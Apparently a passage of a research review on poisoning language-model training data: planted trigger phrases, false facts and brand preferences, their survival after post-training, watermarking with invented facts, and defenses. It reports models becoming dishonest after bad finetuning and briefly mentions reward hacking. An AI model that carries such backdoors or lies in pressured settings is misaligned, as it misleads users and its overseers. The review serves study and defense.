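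OSnews reports that the disease appeared in chatbots' answers within weeks. That was too soon for most models to have trained on it, so the first answers probably came from web searches. Later models may also have trained on the studies or on text that repeated them. To find out, someone would have to ask one of these later models about the disease with web search turned off, and compare its answers with those of a model whose training text ended before 2024.

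*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints about the invented disease in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the models treat the disease as more credible.

### Small shares of the training text

Experiments provide better evidence about training because the researchers know exactly what a model was trained on. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make medical errors. Clinicians judged how harmful the models' answers were without knowing which model had written them.

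Even 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, or about 2,000 documents of the length used in SDF. The result concerns harmful medical statements in general and doesn't show that the models had come to treat any particular claim as true.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of false text determines the outcome. If it did, larger models would be safer because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, which was meant to make the models write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

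The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest training set.

These models learned a response to a trigger phrase rather than a false fact, and they behaved normally unless someone typed the phrase. A false fact about vaccines would have to show up in answers to ordinary questions, for which the model has also learned true answers. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 250 documents how many it would take to plant a false fact.

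### The effect of competing text

Suppose the training text answers a question falsely $n_F$ times and correctly $n_T$ times. A model that simply copied these frequencies would give the false answer with probability

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{n_F}{n_F + n_T}$$

Text about other subjects doesn't appear in this formula, which would explain why the number of documents stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. A new trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so $n_T$ is zero. But if a million passages answer a question correctly, 250 false ones give the false answer a probability of only 0.025%. A larger training set also contains more correct passages about a well-known fact, so the number of false documents needed to change the model's answer should grow.

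Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. This rose to 27 to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The rates probably stayed below the share of false statements because the models had already learned the true answers.

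Typically 25 to 35% of the models' answers matched neither version. This share hardly changed as the false statements increased, so the models didn't become noticeably less decisive. The additional errors mostly replaced correct answers. Individual preferences tended to flip abruptly after a long stable period. With only false statements, a visible shift came after roughly 100,000 tokens.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions in pretraining data, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. Their results suggest that the absolute amount of planted text matters here too. A model with 65 million weights trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and one with 709 million weights on about 284,000, although the larger model trained on 11 times as much text overall. The planted text raised preference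 for the favored brand by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger one. Because people disagree about cars, a planted opinion about them faces much weaker competition from other text than a false claim about the capital of France would.

The amounts of text in these experiments compare as follows with those that Slocum and colleagues needed for SDF:

| Planted content | Amount of text | Competing text |
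|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | None |
| Preference for a brand, raised by about 11 points | About 284,000 tokens | Mixed opinions |
| False claim in a finished assistant | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, about 1 to 5 million tokens | Earlier knowledge, depending on the claim |

The trigger documents were longer, so the difference from SDF is smaller in tokens than in documents. But SDF is a much more favorable setting for implanting a false claim, because its documents make up half or more of the finetuning data and no post-training follows. None of these experiments measured how many pretraining documents it would take to create a deep belief.

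False facts about an invented product or disease are easy to plant because nobody has written anything that contradicts them. A handful of pages can be everything written about the Apollo-9, both in a search engine's index and in a training set. This advantage applies only to questions about the invented thing itself. When users ask for a good wristband or describe sore eyelids, real products or diagnoses are also possible answers, and bixonimania usually came up only after the real diagnoses had been ruled out.

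### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their trigger survives post-training, but other researchers have tested this for planted opinions and facts. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment, 0.1% of the text was invented conversations that favored one product over another or made false comparisons, such as saying that California is larger than Texas. After finetuning on example conversations and further training on human preferences, the models still showed a measurable bias toward the planted answers.

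The planted text totaled about 100 million tokens, 20 times the upper end of the range for SDF. It also looked like conversations between a user and an assistant, which is unusual for text a stranger posts on a website.

Graf and colleagues found a much weaker effect after post-training, especially in larger models. At the same rate of 0.1%, planted conversations raised the preference for the favored brand by 19 points in their largest model (1.3 billion weights). After finetuning on ordinary conversations, 2.6 of those points remained, compared with 7.4 of 18.6 in the smallest model. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation, the effect in the largest model vanished.

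A small effect probably survives in the labeled version, since the preference stayed above the clean model's in all 15 combinations of model size and amount of planted text. The loss may also be smaller than it appears. Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models in the same format as the planted text, but tested the finetuned ones in a different chat format, which might hide some of the remaining preference. Their models are also tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the decline with size continues in larger models.

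### Right answers and wrong decisions

A planted fact can dominate a model's direct answers but have little influence on its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They compared each with a model trained on the same number of true statements.

The models then played a game in which a simple program has to find a country's capital among eight city cards. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a given group of four cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The cards are arranged so that the program still picks the right city if one answer is wrong.

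When asked directly, the models preferred the planted capital in 95.8 to 100% of comparisons. In the game, the program chose it in only 3 to 21% of cases, 2 to 14 points more than after training on true statements. Error correction isn't the main reason for this gap, because even the smallest model's answers to individual questions that separated the two cities matched the planted one only 42% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% in models trained on the truth. The gap may arise because the false statements all followed a few templates. SDF models trained on less varied documents also learned to repeat a claim better than to use it.

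False statements also changed the smallest model's choices in games when it still preferred the true capital. With half as many false statements, it preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the planted capital replaced a correct choice. Asking the model about the capital would not have revealed this influence, because its preference had moved far toward the planted capital without switching to it.

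Training a model on corrections can restore its factual answers without restoring its ability to make decisions based on those facts. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements that shuffled the capitals of 11 countries, then on the correct capitals. The models again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the success rate fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The large drop may therefore depend on shuffling the capitals among countries without keeping any true statements.

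Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 over fires they were accused of lighting deliberately. Facebook posts claimed that police there had arrested more than 180 people for arson. After training on these posts, models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183.

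The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the model the false story. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described the people as charged never led to it, even when they gave the false number, 183. Searching a model's answers for the false number would therefore miss much of the misinformation.

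### Wrong data and dishonesty

False training data can also make a model less honest about things it knows. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into a standard set of instructions and responses. They then used the MASK test, in which a model answers a factual question twice, first when asked plainly and then in a situation that encourages lying. The test counts a model as dishonest if its second answer contradicts its first, whether or not the first was true.

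When 1% of the finetuning examples were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than that of a model finetuned without the wrong examples. Llama-3.1-8B's score was only 8% lower than the original's. Mixtures with 5 to 20% wrong answers had little effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

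A second test, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, gave different results for the two models. Qwen's rate of deception rose steadily from 19% with no wrong examples to 26% when 20% of the examples were wrong. Llama's rate fluctuated, from 26% with no wrong examples to 21% when 5% were wrong, 31% when 30% were wrong and 27% when half were wrong. The amount of wrong data that causes dishonesty therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

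The explanation suggested for reward hacking may apply here too, since an assistant that gives bad medical advice is more likely to be one that lies. Hu and colleagues used deliberately misleading answers, so a similar number of honest mistakes might do less harm.

Adding more clean data doesn't always help. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on their own, but adding 100,000 clean ones made a model answer in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name "Michael".

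### Invented facts as markers

Because no other facts compete with them, invented facts are also useful to people who want to know whether a developer trained on their data. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes adding plausible facts about invented things to a dataset and later asking a model about them.

Suppose a publisher invents a dish and picks its main ingredient at random from 1,000 possibilities. A model that never read the dataset might have a favorite ingredient, but the chance that it matches the publisher's choice is still 1 in 1,000. If the publisher invents $m$ dishes and picks each ingredient independently from $K$ possibilities, the chance of guessing them all is

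$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^m$$

With $K = 1{,}000$, two correct answers would happen by luck only once in a million times.

The paper reports that such markers withstand filtering and that models memorize them from very little text. Because of cost, the tests used small models trained from scratch and larger ones given further training, but not a full-size pretraining run. The publisher also has to turn off the chatbot's web search, if it has one, because otherwise a correct answer might only mean that the chatbot found the dataset online.

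*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) objects that invented facts can change the meaning of the data, and proposes a method that better preserves that meaning. The 2025 paper argues that any loss of quality matters only to people who take the data without permission. But anyone who later uses a model trained on that data could also get the invented facts as answers.

### Defenses

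Most text that a stranger adds to a website never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for reader comments, using a sample of pages from Common Crawl and the filters behind an open training dataset:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.13\%$$

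This is still twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that dataset. The filters removed about 95% of the pages with planted comments and 93% of the pages with ordinary ones, so they apparently rejected most of these pages for reasons unrelated to the false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text and flagging comments that appear between two crawls of the same page, but they didn't test either idea.

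Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes strange material such as gibberish but preserves about two thirds of the planted claims, which look like information worth keeping when written in normal prose.

Further training on clean text gives inconsistent protection. It slowly weakened a trigger in one experiment by Souly and colleagues. But when Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that didn't mention the affected countries, answers beginning with the planted capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers, but this requires knowing which facts are false.

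General tests are poor at detecting planted facts. The corrupted medical models did as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's models, training on false capitals lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 4.4 points, but training on true statements lowered it by almost as much. The difference due to the false content was only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

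Checking the answers has worked better, at least in medicine. Alber and colleagues compared models' statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm. The method needs a reliable database, which exists for drug interactions but not for most consumer products.

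Chatbots that search the web have to check pages as they read them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends verifying where retrieved content comes from, and argues that malicious instructions in such content are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. It reports no measurements of how well these checks work. Counting sources alone would have failed for the Apollo-9, because one person had published all the articles that recommended it.
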